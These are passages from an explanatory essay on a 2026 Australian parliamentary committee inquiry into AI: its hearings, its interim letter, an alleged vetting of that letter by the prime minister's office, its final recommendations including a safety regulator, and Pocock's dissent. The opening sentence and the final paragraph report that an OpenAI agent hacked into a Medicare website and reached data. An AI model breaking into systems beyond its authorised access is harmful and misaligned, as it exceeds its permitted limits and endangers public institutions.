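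Australians then learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked into a website of Medicare, the public health insurer, and reached non-sensitive data. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer flew in for the first hearing in October, and that Anthropic called in its submission for the industry to slow down. The committee's interim letter to the prime minister dealt with copyright, infrastructure and oversight of government systems. Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a new safety regulator among them, whereas the 2024 committee had not recommended even an institute.

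That would fit the idea that incidents lead to commitments, but two years of progress in AI and a different set of members could also explain it. The government may have had some influence too. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office marked up a draft of the interim letter. Pocock objected, while the committee's two leaders said the committee was working independently.

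The committee also wanted to rely on experts for its questions. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI who had warned the Lords in 2017 that remote threats were getting too much attention, wrote that members should have asked OpenAI harder questions. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, describes the deputy chair, Jonathon Duniam, demanding to know why Walsh had not supplied them.

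Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent to the final report. He accused the major parties of not taking the risks of AI seriously. According to the Communist Party of Australia's *Pocock* (2026), the risks he stressed were lost jobs, the cost of data centres and unpaid artists, though the paper may have picked the parts its readers care about most. If the account is representative, Pocock was concentrating on nearer harms in 2026, even though he had asked for a safety centre in 2024 and an AI agent had since broken into a government website.
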